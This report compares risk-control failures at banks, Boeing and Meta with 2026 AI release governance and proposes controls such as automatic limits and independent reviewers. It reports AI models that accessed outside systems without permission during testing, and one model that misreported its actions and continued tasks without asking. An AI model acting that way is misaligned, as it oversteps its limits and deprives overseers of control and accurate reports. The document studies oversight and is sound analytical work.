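A developer reduces total risk by stopping only if it removes more risk than its absence adds, for instance because customers move to a less careful competitor. In a hypothetical case, if stopping removed a 1% chance of catastrophe but raised the chance elsewhere by 2 percentage points, total risk would increase.

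However, *d* is uncertain, and the company estimating *d* earns money if the estimate is high. Small shares of the risk also matter. If five developers each independently create a 1% chance of catastrophe, each can describe its own share as small, but together they create a chance of almost 5%. Anthropic's rules partly address this problem by requiring the company to say when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if its competitors' models are as bad.

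The strongest reply to Anthropic's argument is that, according to its own policy, the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the general promise because it forecast that situation. Preparing early is sensible if the forecast is right, but dropping the promise also meant that other developers lost an example of a company that had bound itself to stop.

### The model OpenAI did not release

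OpenAI showed in 2026 that a developer can slow down without waiting for other developers to do the same. In August, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

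Another model, Astra, was the first OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September.

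On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

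OpenAI cancelled this launch because of poor behaviour, despite better performance, whereas in the GPT-4o case it had put favourable results ahead of doubts about behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a launch. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, though Jain's published remarks do not connect the two.

Commercial interests may also have favoured caution more than they did in 2025, when users liked flattery, at least at first. Businesses that let an AI agent work on their systems have much less reason to like one that misreports what it did or uses services without permission. OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing such a model, much as X lost advertisers. Because Jain compared the model with its predecessor, the result shows that OpenAI would not accept a decline in these two areas, but it does not show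 that the earlier model was safe enough.

### What holding back cost

No public figure shows how much revenue OpenAI gave up by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had other new products to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, earlier that September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It was also short of computing power, and on 11 September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that cannot serve more customers loses less by delaying a product. The gap was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

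In a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, OpenAI said that its August pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In November, the company also said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). Both statements are plausible, but they also support OpenAI's case for common rules that would slow its competitors too.

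Altman had told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with other developers, though agreement might be difficult. That month he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's policy staff also backed international standards for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop" (OpenAI).

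On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable. A safety case would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue the run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve.

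### Doubts among employees

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report does not give the number who held each view.

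Other employees had already left Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

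The resignations are stronger evidence of sincere concern than anonymous remarks, because leaving can mean giving up a well-paid job. They do not show whether a particular release was unsafe. They may also weaken the remaining safeguards, since a company that loses its most worried employees has fewer people to object to the next launch. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave anyway.

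Employees were also debating whether to use the strongest models only inside their companies. This would prevent misuse by the public but not every other danger, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The model that prompted OpenAI's August pause reached outside systems before any release, so a test just before launch would have come too late. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significant extra risk, but staff may already have used the model for weeks by then.

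### Who could stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether a release can go ahead. Neither is an independent check, because the officer is an employee and the chief executive is responsible for both the business and its safety. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use employment agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

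The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, is closer to being independent. For most releases, the chief executive and the officer only have to inform the trust and the board of their decision. But the trust and the board must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. This gives outsiders a say when Anthropic uses the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to misuse. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

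Those reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Under the policy, they have 30 days to publish their views but cannot delay a release. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its current models did not yet require such a review, although it was already running trials of the process.

OpenAI has said less about who made its decisions. In its account of the GPT-4o update, it wrote that "we" decided to launch and named no individual or committee. In September 2026, its researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and its head of safety systems explained the cancellation. This suggests that the safety staff had real influence, although they were employees of the company that wanted to sell the model.

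## Which institutional features kept safeguards in place

The companies differed in who bore the losses from mistakes, whether their controls could block anything, and who could change or override those controls. A dash means that a question does not apply or cannot be answered from the documents.

| Case | Who bore the loss | Did the control block or warn? | Who could change the limit or measure? | Could an independent check stop the activity? | Was valuable business exempt? | Penalty and money at stake |
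|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Its shareholders | Warned | Chief executive (limit); model reviewers (risk model) | Reviewers could refuse the model; the regulator did not act | — | $920 million, about 1% of 2012 revenue |
| Knight, 2012 | Knight | Neither; the limit had no link to orders | Knight | No | — | $12 million, under 3% of the trading loss |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Citigroup | Both | Electronic trading staff | Monitors could raise the alarm, but did so too late | — | £61.6 million, more than the trading loss |
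| Boeing, to 2019 | Passengers and crews, then Boeing | Relied mainly on pilots | Boeing's managers and engineers | The FAA could, but delegated most approvals | Yes, from modern cockpit alerts | $243.6 million criminal penalty; simulator training would have cost $200–400 million on Southwest's order |
| Countrywide, 2007–08 | Mostly the buyers of its loans | Warned | Division managers | No; auditors saw loans after funding | — | Nothing after the appeal, on loans sold for about $3 billion |
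| Pandemic lending, 2020–21 | Taxpayers | Blocked some applications | Fintech companies | Partner banks could refuse loans or leave | Yes, at Blueacorn | No known action over supervision by late 2022; Blueacorn and Womply earned over $3 billion |
| Meta's ads, 2022–26 | Users | Blocked near-certain fraud; raised the price for other suspects | Meta's managers | Only governments, as in Taiwan | Yes | Up to $1 billion expected, against $7 billion a year from the riskiest ads |
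| Posts on Meta and X, 2022–26 | People the posts attacked; X also lost advertisers | Blocked above a threshold | Chief executive or owner | Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts only | — | €120 million for X, over other duties |
| AI developers, 2025–26 | Users, and possibly the public | Warned | The companies | At Anthropic, the board and an outside trust in some cases | — | — |

Comparisons within a single case deserve the most weight, because much else about the business stayed the same while the safeguard differed. On that basis, with some help from research on other firms, the features rank in this order, from the best supported to the weakest:

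1. Controls that stop an action automatically
2. Reviewers who can stop the activity and whose income does not depend on approving it
3. Penalties that grow with each harmful case
4. Outside control over how a business measures its risk
5. No exemptions for valuable customers
6. Making the firm bear its own losses
7. More reports and warnings

### Controls that stop an action automatically

At Citigroup, hard limits blocked over half of a mistaken order, but soft warnings blocked none of it. The New York desk's basket limit would have blocked the whole order. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic stops for some strategies, but the router that failed had none.

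Automatic stops rank first because they work whatever the cause of the failure. A hard limit blocks typing errors as well as reckless trades, even when nobody is paying attention, while a fine deters only firms that have thought about the risk.

Someone still has to set a hard limit at a sensible value. Citigroup had set its limit for a single stock at $2 billion, and cut it to $250 million three days after the error, according to the FCA. Automatic stops are also less suitable when it is hard to define in advance what should be blocked. A platform cannot define an unacceptable joke as precisely as a broker can decide that no genuine basket will exceed $4 billion. Meta's automatic removals took down many harmless posts, so content moderation fits this ranking least well.

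JPMorgan chose not to use automatic stops. The Senate subcommittee learned that the bank meant its limits as "guidelines and red flags", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, and Dimon said that a breach was supposed to prompt discussion, not halt trading. That can work when a position takes weeks to build, because there is time to talk, but the subcommittee found few messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the strategy made sense.

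Four of the firms already had a better control elsewhere in the company. Besides Knight and Citigroup, JPMorgan had concentration limits in its Investment Bank, and Boeing had a safer version of MCAS on its tanker. These firms knew how to build the missing control, but apparently nobody was responsible for extending it company-wide. The pattern may be less striking than it looks, because a large company has so many desks and products that an investigator who searches for a better control will often find one.

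### Reviewers who can say no

A randomised experiment at factories in Gujarat, India, offers the best evidence that a reviewer's independence matters. Heavily polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

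Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the experiment assigned to it at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings.
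- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the normal arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to do this, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than judgements about flight software.

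Boeing's authorized representatives, like Gujarat's ordinary auditors, were paid by the company that wanted approval. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business.

In the pandemic loan programme, Bluevine strengthened its fraud checks under pressure from Celtic Bank, which could refuse to make the loans. Kabbage itself made over half of its loans by value, so it probably had less to fear from a dissatisfied partner when it cut its fraud staff.

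A reviewer also needs information and must be willing to use it. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated the safety analyses covering MCAS to Boeing, and JPMorgan's examiners did not follow up on the breach reports they received.

### Penalties that grow with the harm

Meta verified its advertisers in Taiwan, where it faced a fine for every unverified scam ad. It cancelled its plan to verify advertisers worldwide. Elsewhere, extra scams would add little to the fines it expected.

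JPMorgan's settlements came to only about 1% of the $97 billion in revenue reported in its *2012 Annual Report*, but a larger fine might have made no difference. Knight already stood to lose far more from a faulty router than any regulator was likely to fine it, and it still had not connected a limit to the router. Penalties work best on a firm that is weighing revenue against punishment, as Meta's staff did in writing, and less well on one that has overlooked the danger.

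### Control over how risk is measured

A new risk model gave JPMorgan's traders more room to take risks than the higher limit that the chief executive approved. The man who built the model also provided analysis to the traders, according to DealBook's *Report Details Missteps in Trading at JPMorgan* (2013). Meta likewise writes the rules for its own estimate of harmful posts.

JPMorgan's experience only partly supports giving outsiders control of the measure. Regulators had introduced the Comprehensive Risk Measure, but staff dismissed it, and no rule required them to reduce the portfolio in response. A measure that the business cannot rewrite is therefore useful mainly when somebody enforces a limit based on it.

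### Exemptions for valuable customers

Blueacorn and Meta both exempted some of their most valuable customers from safeguards. In both cases, someone other than the company bore the loss, so it is hard to tell how much damage the exemptions did by themselves. Safeguards also weakened at Knight and Countrywide, where no customer exemptions are known. Ending exemptions would remove an obvious weakness, but only in the minority of cases that had them.

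### Bearing the loss

JPMorgan, Knight and Citigroup all had poor safeguards, even though they bore almost all of their own trading losses. Bearing the losses is therefore not enough by itself to make a firm keep strict safeguards, contrary to what the opening section's model predicts.

Firms may not learn much from past losses either. Russia's 1998 financial crisis hurt many banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that the American banks whose shares did worst on bad days that year did not later strengthen their risk management more than other banks did.

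The pandemic loans pose the opposite problem for the theory. Hardly any lender had money at risk, but Square and Intuit, which had reputations to protect, still had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans.

A firm may repair a safeguard faster when it bears the loss itself. Citigroup, which bore the loss from its error, added the missing basket limit 11 days later, two years before it was fined. Countrywide's managers, who had sold most of the risk, responded to bad results by restricting who could see them. Meta disbanded its anti-fraud team for China after the share of its revenue there from banned ads had halved. These examples fit the theory, but Citigroup's error was also hard to ignore because the whole market could see it within minutes.

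### More reports and warnings

In most of the cases, someone with authority had enough information to investigate. Managers at JPMorgan, Countrywide and Womply received warnings while there was still time to act. Another report to the same managers would probably have changed little.

Reports can also fail to show that a control is missing. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that later made the $444 billion error, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. They judged four of them badly designed, rated overall effectiveness at 79% (15 of 19), and noted that conditions were improving. A missing basket limit would not lower such a score, because the score counts only existing controls. Knight's compliance staff had made a similar mistake by checking only the controls on their list.

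Better delivery of existing information could have helped in a few cases. Boeing's representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result but apparently did not pass it to the regulator. Countrywide stopped telling loan specialists about their errors. Knight's 97 emails arrived before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts.

### Risk departments at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli chose their banks by size, without regard to whether they had failed. They took the 100 largest bank holding companies (firms that own banks) in the United States at the end of 2007 and studied the 72 whose shares traded publicly. These held 78% of the banking system's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers recorded six facts about each company:

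- Whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the company
- Whether that officer was an executive
- Whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- How the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- Whether that committee met more often than average

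They combined these into one index with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to items that tend to vary together. They used pay as a rough measure of power, assuming that a company values an officer it pays well.

The measure of large-loss risk was the average fall in each company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had falls about 10.6% smaller in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

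Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. The average fall was 4.7%, so a stronger risk department would bring it down to between about 4.4% and 4.1%, a useful but small improvement. Banks with strong risk departments also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this link was no longer statistically significant after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

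Cautious executives may both avoid risk and hire powerful risk officers, so the officers might not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting cultural differences between banks. They still considered it very difficult to separate the officers' effect from that of the executives' caution. Their sample also leaves out any bank that had failed or merged before the end of 2007.

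The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act made a better test possible by requiring publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. Four economists compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and with banks just below the $10 billion line. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, reported in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They found no significant effect on risk in 83% of the versions, an increase in 14%, and a decrease in 3%.

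Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that risk committees did not lower risk at banks that created them because the law required it. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially if its members had more expertise. Stulz (2021) noted in an earlier summary under the same title that most banks covered by the requirement already had one. The researchers concluded from interviews that these committees actively monitor management, but that tasks imposed by regulators leave them less room to do so. Another analysis of the same law found that the committees did reduce risk, so the question remains open.

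These results contradict Ellul and Yerramilli less than they first seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measured rank, pay, experience and activity, whereas a bank can meet a legal requirement by filling a post and giving its holder little power. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion.

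A risk officer's aims matter as well. According to the University of Toronto, the sociologist Kim Pernell and colleagues studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer were more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives. Many risk officers had come to see their job as maximising profit for a given amount of risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), which describes the same research, adds that trading managers may have policed themselves less once they thought managing risk was somebody else's job.

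Causation could partly run the other way, since Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with large derivatives businesses tended to build stronger risk departments. The two studies also measured different things, and a bank can hold more derivatives yet suffer smaller falls on its worst days.

Whom the officer reports to may also matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher returns in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. This fits the result from Gujarat, but it is weaker evidence than that experiment because the banks chose their own reporting lines.

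### The problem of studying only failures

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, and a feature common among failures may be just as common among successes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 firms ignore some of their warnings and that 1% of firms fail, whether or not they ignore warnings. Nine of the ten failures will then involve ignored warnings. An investigator who reads only about the failures may conclude that ignoring warnings caused them, even though it made no difference in this example.

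Comparisons within cases reduce this problem but do not remove it. Citigroup's hard and soft limits applied to the same order, so the difference in their effect is clear. But regulators examined that order because the soft limits had failed. On other days, traders may have read a soft warning and corrected a mistake that regulators never reported.

Many of the documents come from congressional investigators, prosecutors and campaign groups, who choose the passages that support their criticism, and a company that settles has little reason to dispute every detail. Companies' own investigations have the opposite bias. JPMorgan's board concluded that it had done little wrong, but Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the SEC, told Fortune (2013) that hiring outside law firms did not make such a review less biased if the bank's employees directed it.

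Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Senate's investigators reviewed 90,000 documents about JPMorgan's losses, according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, and the House collected an estimated 600,000 pages about the 737 MAX. If one page in 10,000 contained a doubt that later looked justified, the House would have found 60 such pages. Judging whether managers should have acted also requires counting the equally worrying messages about problems that never occurred. Countrywide's loans give a rare indication of how common such false alarms are, since nearly half of the files its reviewers flagged may have been acceptable.

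Commercial pressure is also only one possible explanation for weak safeguards. Knight's failure looks more like incompetence than greed, and politics probably influenced both Meta's new speech rules and Musk's decision to readmit banned users. Congress knowingly accepted some fraud in the pandemic programme to get money to businesses quickly, which was a defensible choice in April 2020. Which remedy would help depends on the cause. A larger fine might have influenced Meta's advertising policy, but Knight needed a second technician and a working limit.

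### What a fairer sample would contain

A fairer study would choose its firms before anyone knew which would fail. It could take every broker that the market access rule covers, record which ones use hard limits and who can change those limits, and follow all the brokers for several years. The research on pandemic loans comes close, because Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan applied the same tests to every lender in the programme. With added data on each lender's staffing, contracts and supervision, researchers could compare Bluevine and Kabbage with hundreds of others.

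Researchers would also have to count near misses. When a broker's hard limit blocks a mistaken $5 billion order, the broker loses nothing and receives no penalty, so there is hardly any public record that the limit worked. Researchers would need confidential access to records of blocked orders, overridden warnings and cancelled launches. They would also have to count the harmless cases that the safeguard blocked, because otherwise the strictest firm would always appear to be the best.

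Serious failures are too rare to show on their own whether a safeguard works. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If researchers follow 100 firms with the safeguard and 100 without it for ten years, they should expect about five disasters in the first group and ten in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Smaller errors happen often enough to allow a clearer comparison. The most convincing study would assign the safeguard at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors, or compare otherwise similar firms on either side of a legal threshold.

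## What the cases imply for controls on AI deployment

The failures at these firms suggest six requirements for companies that release AI models or use them in their business. The evidence is strongest for automatic stops and independent reviewers, and weaker for the ban on exemptions. Figures such as the 30-day delay are illustrative.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| A named person outside the product line can stop a release | Countrywide's Rebecca Mairone ran the fast loan process and controlled the reports on its quality |
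| The company records its reasons and waits 30 days before loosening a threshold | Citigroup tripled a trading trigger in March 2020 and did not review it for two years |
| The company runs old and new tests side by side and rescales the limit | JPMorgan halved its measured risk but kept the same limit |
| Software stops the system at set values | Knight's $2 million limit had no link to its orders |
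| No customer escapes a safeguard by bringing in revenue | Meta tolerated more than 500 strikes from some large advertisers |
| Penalties exceed the gain from breaking the rule | Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, against about $7 billion a year from its riskiest ads |

### How the requirements would work

The person who can stop a release should earn no bonus for launches or user growth, and should see test results directly. Warnings from staff who lack that power are easy to ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But someone who takes the blame for harmful releases and gets no credit for useful ones may block releases too often. The board should therefore be able to overrule that person's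 refusal, as long as it sends written reasons to the regulator.

The 30-day delay would apply only to loosening a threshold, so a company could tighten one immediately. In an emergency it could also loosen one immediately, but the change would expire after two weeks unless someone renewed it. An expiry date would have made Citigroup's staff check whether the pandemic still justified their looser trigger.

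Automatic shutdown suits AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Suppose an agent that normally pays £20,000 of invoices a day develops a fault and sends £2,000 a second. A limit of £100,000 a day would stop it after 50 seconds. If the company relied on an employee who noticed after ten minutes, it would lose £1.2 million. The control has to run outside the model, where the agent cannot change it, and leave unfinished transactions in a safe state.

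Automatic limits could also contain models during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Software that cut the connection when a model contacted an unapproved address could act before staff understood what had gone wrong. Automatic limits are much less useful for harms such as flattery, because no single number separates a kind answer from a dangerous one.

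Some exemptions are sensible. A security researcher may need a model that answers hacking questions the public version refuses. The company should grant that access after checking who the researcher is and what the work involves, and it should apply the same checks to a customer that spends millions.

Penalties have to allow for the chance of escaping punishment. If breaking a rule earns a company *G* and regulators punish it with probability *q*, the penalty *F* deters a company that cares only about money when

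*F* > *G* / *q*.

For example, if an early launch is worth $50 million and regulators catch one violation in four, the penalty must exceed $200 million.

### Replacing a release test: an example

Suppose a developer tests each model on 100 hacking tasks. If a model completes more than 20, the developer cannot release it without stronger protections. Researchers then propose a new test, also with 100 tasks, on which models score half as high. The next model due for release completes 30 tasks on the old test and 15 on the new one.

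If the developer switches tests and leaves the limit at 20, the model passes, although it is as capable as before. A score of 20 on the new test corresponds to 40 on the old one, so the developer has in effect doubled the limit. JPMorgan's traders were able to take more risk under an unchanged limit in the same way.

The rule should require the developer to run both tests on the new model and on earlier ones, and to find the new score that matches the old limit. If a model that scores *x* on the old test scores *f*(*x*) on the new one, and the old limit is *L*, the new limit is

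*L*′ = *f*(*L*).

Here that is 10, so the model that scored 15 still needs the stronger protections.

The developer has to measure this relationship near the limit, because scores may halve for weak models but not for strong ones.

| New score as a share of the old score, near the limit | New limit that matches the old one | What happens if the developer simply sets the limit at 10 |
|---|---|---|
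| 40% | 8 | Models scoring up to 25 on the old test pass |
| 50% | 10 | The rule is as strict as before |
| 60% | 12 | Models scoring 17 or more on the old test fail |

Models with the same score on the old test may get different scores on the new one. If models that scored 20 on the old test score between 8 and 12 on the new one, a limit of 8 is the cautious choice, though it would require protections for some models that the old rule would have passed. For the next three releases, a model should have to pass both tests.

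The researchers may have a good reason for the lower scores. Perhaps the answers to some old tasks had leaked into the training data, so the old test made models look more capable than they were. That could justify a limit above 10, but the developer should treat the increase as a separate decision, with written reasons, the named person's approval and a 30-day wait. JPMorgan's analysts similarly believed that their old model overstated risk, and the bank's losses were evidence against that belief. The developer could check which test better predicts an independent result, such as whether a model can break into a network built for the purpose.

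Eventually a test becomes too easy, and nearly every model completes all the tasks. The test then can't rank the models, but they have all passed the limit of 20, so the protections should stay until results from a new test justify removing them.

### Bank guidance on models, 2011 to 2026

American bank supervisors recommended much of this before JPMorgan's losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger of basing decisions on a model that is wrong or misused. The supervisors told banks to compare both the original and the adjusted model with actual results. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original.

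In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC called for "effective challenge" from reviewers with suitable incentives, enough expertise and the influence to get a model changed. They said reviewers should generally have no stake in whether a model passed. If reviewers found serious faults, the bank should use the model only under very tight constraints or not at all. The regulators also warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to error, and that people using a model were less likely to question results that favoured them.

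Less than ten months after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan approved its spreadsheet-based risk model with little testing. Regulators can describe safeguards in practical detail, and a bank can still fail to apply them. SR 11-7's passage on comparing old and new models also left out adjusting the risk limit, the step that mattered most in 2012.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge but drops the passage on testing the original and adjusted models in parallel. Banks will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

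The new guidance also lets a bank use a model before checking it if there is "an urgent business need". The 2011 version allowed unchecked models too, but its example was a shortage of data. JPMorgan's traders could have claimed an urgent business need in January 2012, when they were in breach of a limit. The exception is reasonable in a sudden crisis, when a bank may have nothing better, and the agencies recommend closer monitoring or limits on the model's use. But the people who want to use the model should not decide whether the need is urgent.

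SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of both. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argued that the old framework suited language models poorly but that removing it without a replacement was risky.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, though it sets no enforceable standards. OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it failed rather than by how advanced it is, so a simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may also name the people accountable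 for each system, require approval at important stages and plan how to suspend it.

### Laws and voluntary commitments in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the newest set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). They agreed to set up four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino reported.

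The table compares the accord with the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models.

| Requirement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can stop a release | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | Developers describe their internal governance | A board committee oversees the controls, with no stated power over releases |
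| Reasons and a delay before loosening | No fixed delay | Reasons within 30 days of changing a safety framework | None |
| Old and new tests side by side | Tests must reflect the state of the art, but no parallel run | None | None |
| Automatic shutdown | A stop procedure for high-risk systems, which a person may operate; postponed | None | Monitoring of models, with no set values |
| No exemptions by revenue | No specific ban | No specific ban | None |
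| Penalties | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

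The Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's credit, would cover some of the decisions in these cases more directly. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a legitimate reason for delay, but the delay leaves the stop procedure without legal force for at least another year.

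SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to loosen a rule quietly, but the public may learn of the change only after the company has released a model under the new framework.

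New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For the early launch worth $50 million, California would need to prove 200 separate violations to reach the $200 million penalty. The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, more than the $200 million needed. These are maximum penalties, and regulators may impose much less.

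### Who appoints and pays the auditors

The six companies that signed the accord will choose and pay their own auditors. They have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies must also form their internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date.

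The minimum standards for those controls are the companies' own internal standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets standards that are too weak. The standards are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors' appointment. By 31 January, each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

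The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests an alternative. AI developers could pay into a central fund, and a public body could choose the auditor for each model and repeat a sample of the tests. The body would need to find auditors with enough expertise and no ties to competitors, which may be difficult in a small field. Developers would also have to let auditors examine unreleased models, so the auditors would need strict security.

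SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but leaves the choice to them. The EU comes closest to independent appointment, because the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's information is inadequate or to investigate a serious risk, but it does not have to evaluate models before every release.

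### Where the comparison with banks and aircraft breaks down

AI models change much faster than aircraft. Boeing spent more than five years developing the 737 MAX, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. A 30-day wait before every release would take up about half that gap, which is one reason to apply the delay only to loosening a threshold. Tests also become outdated quickly, so a developer will have to use the procedure for replacing them far more often than a bank does.

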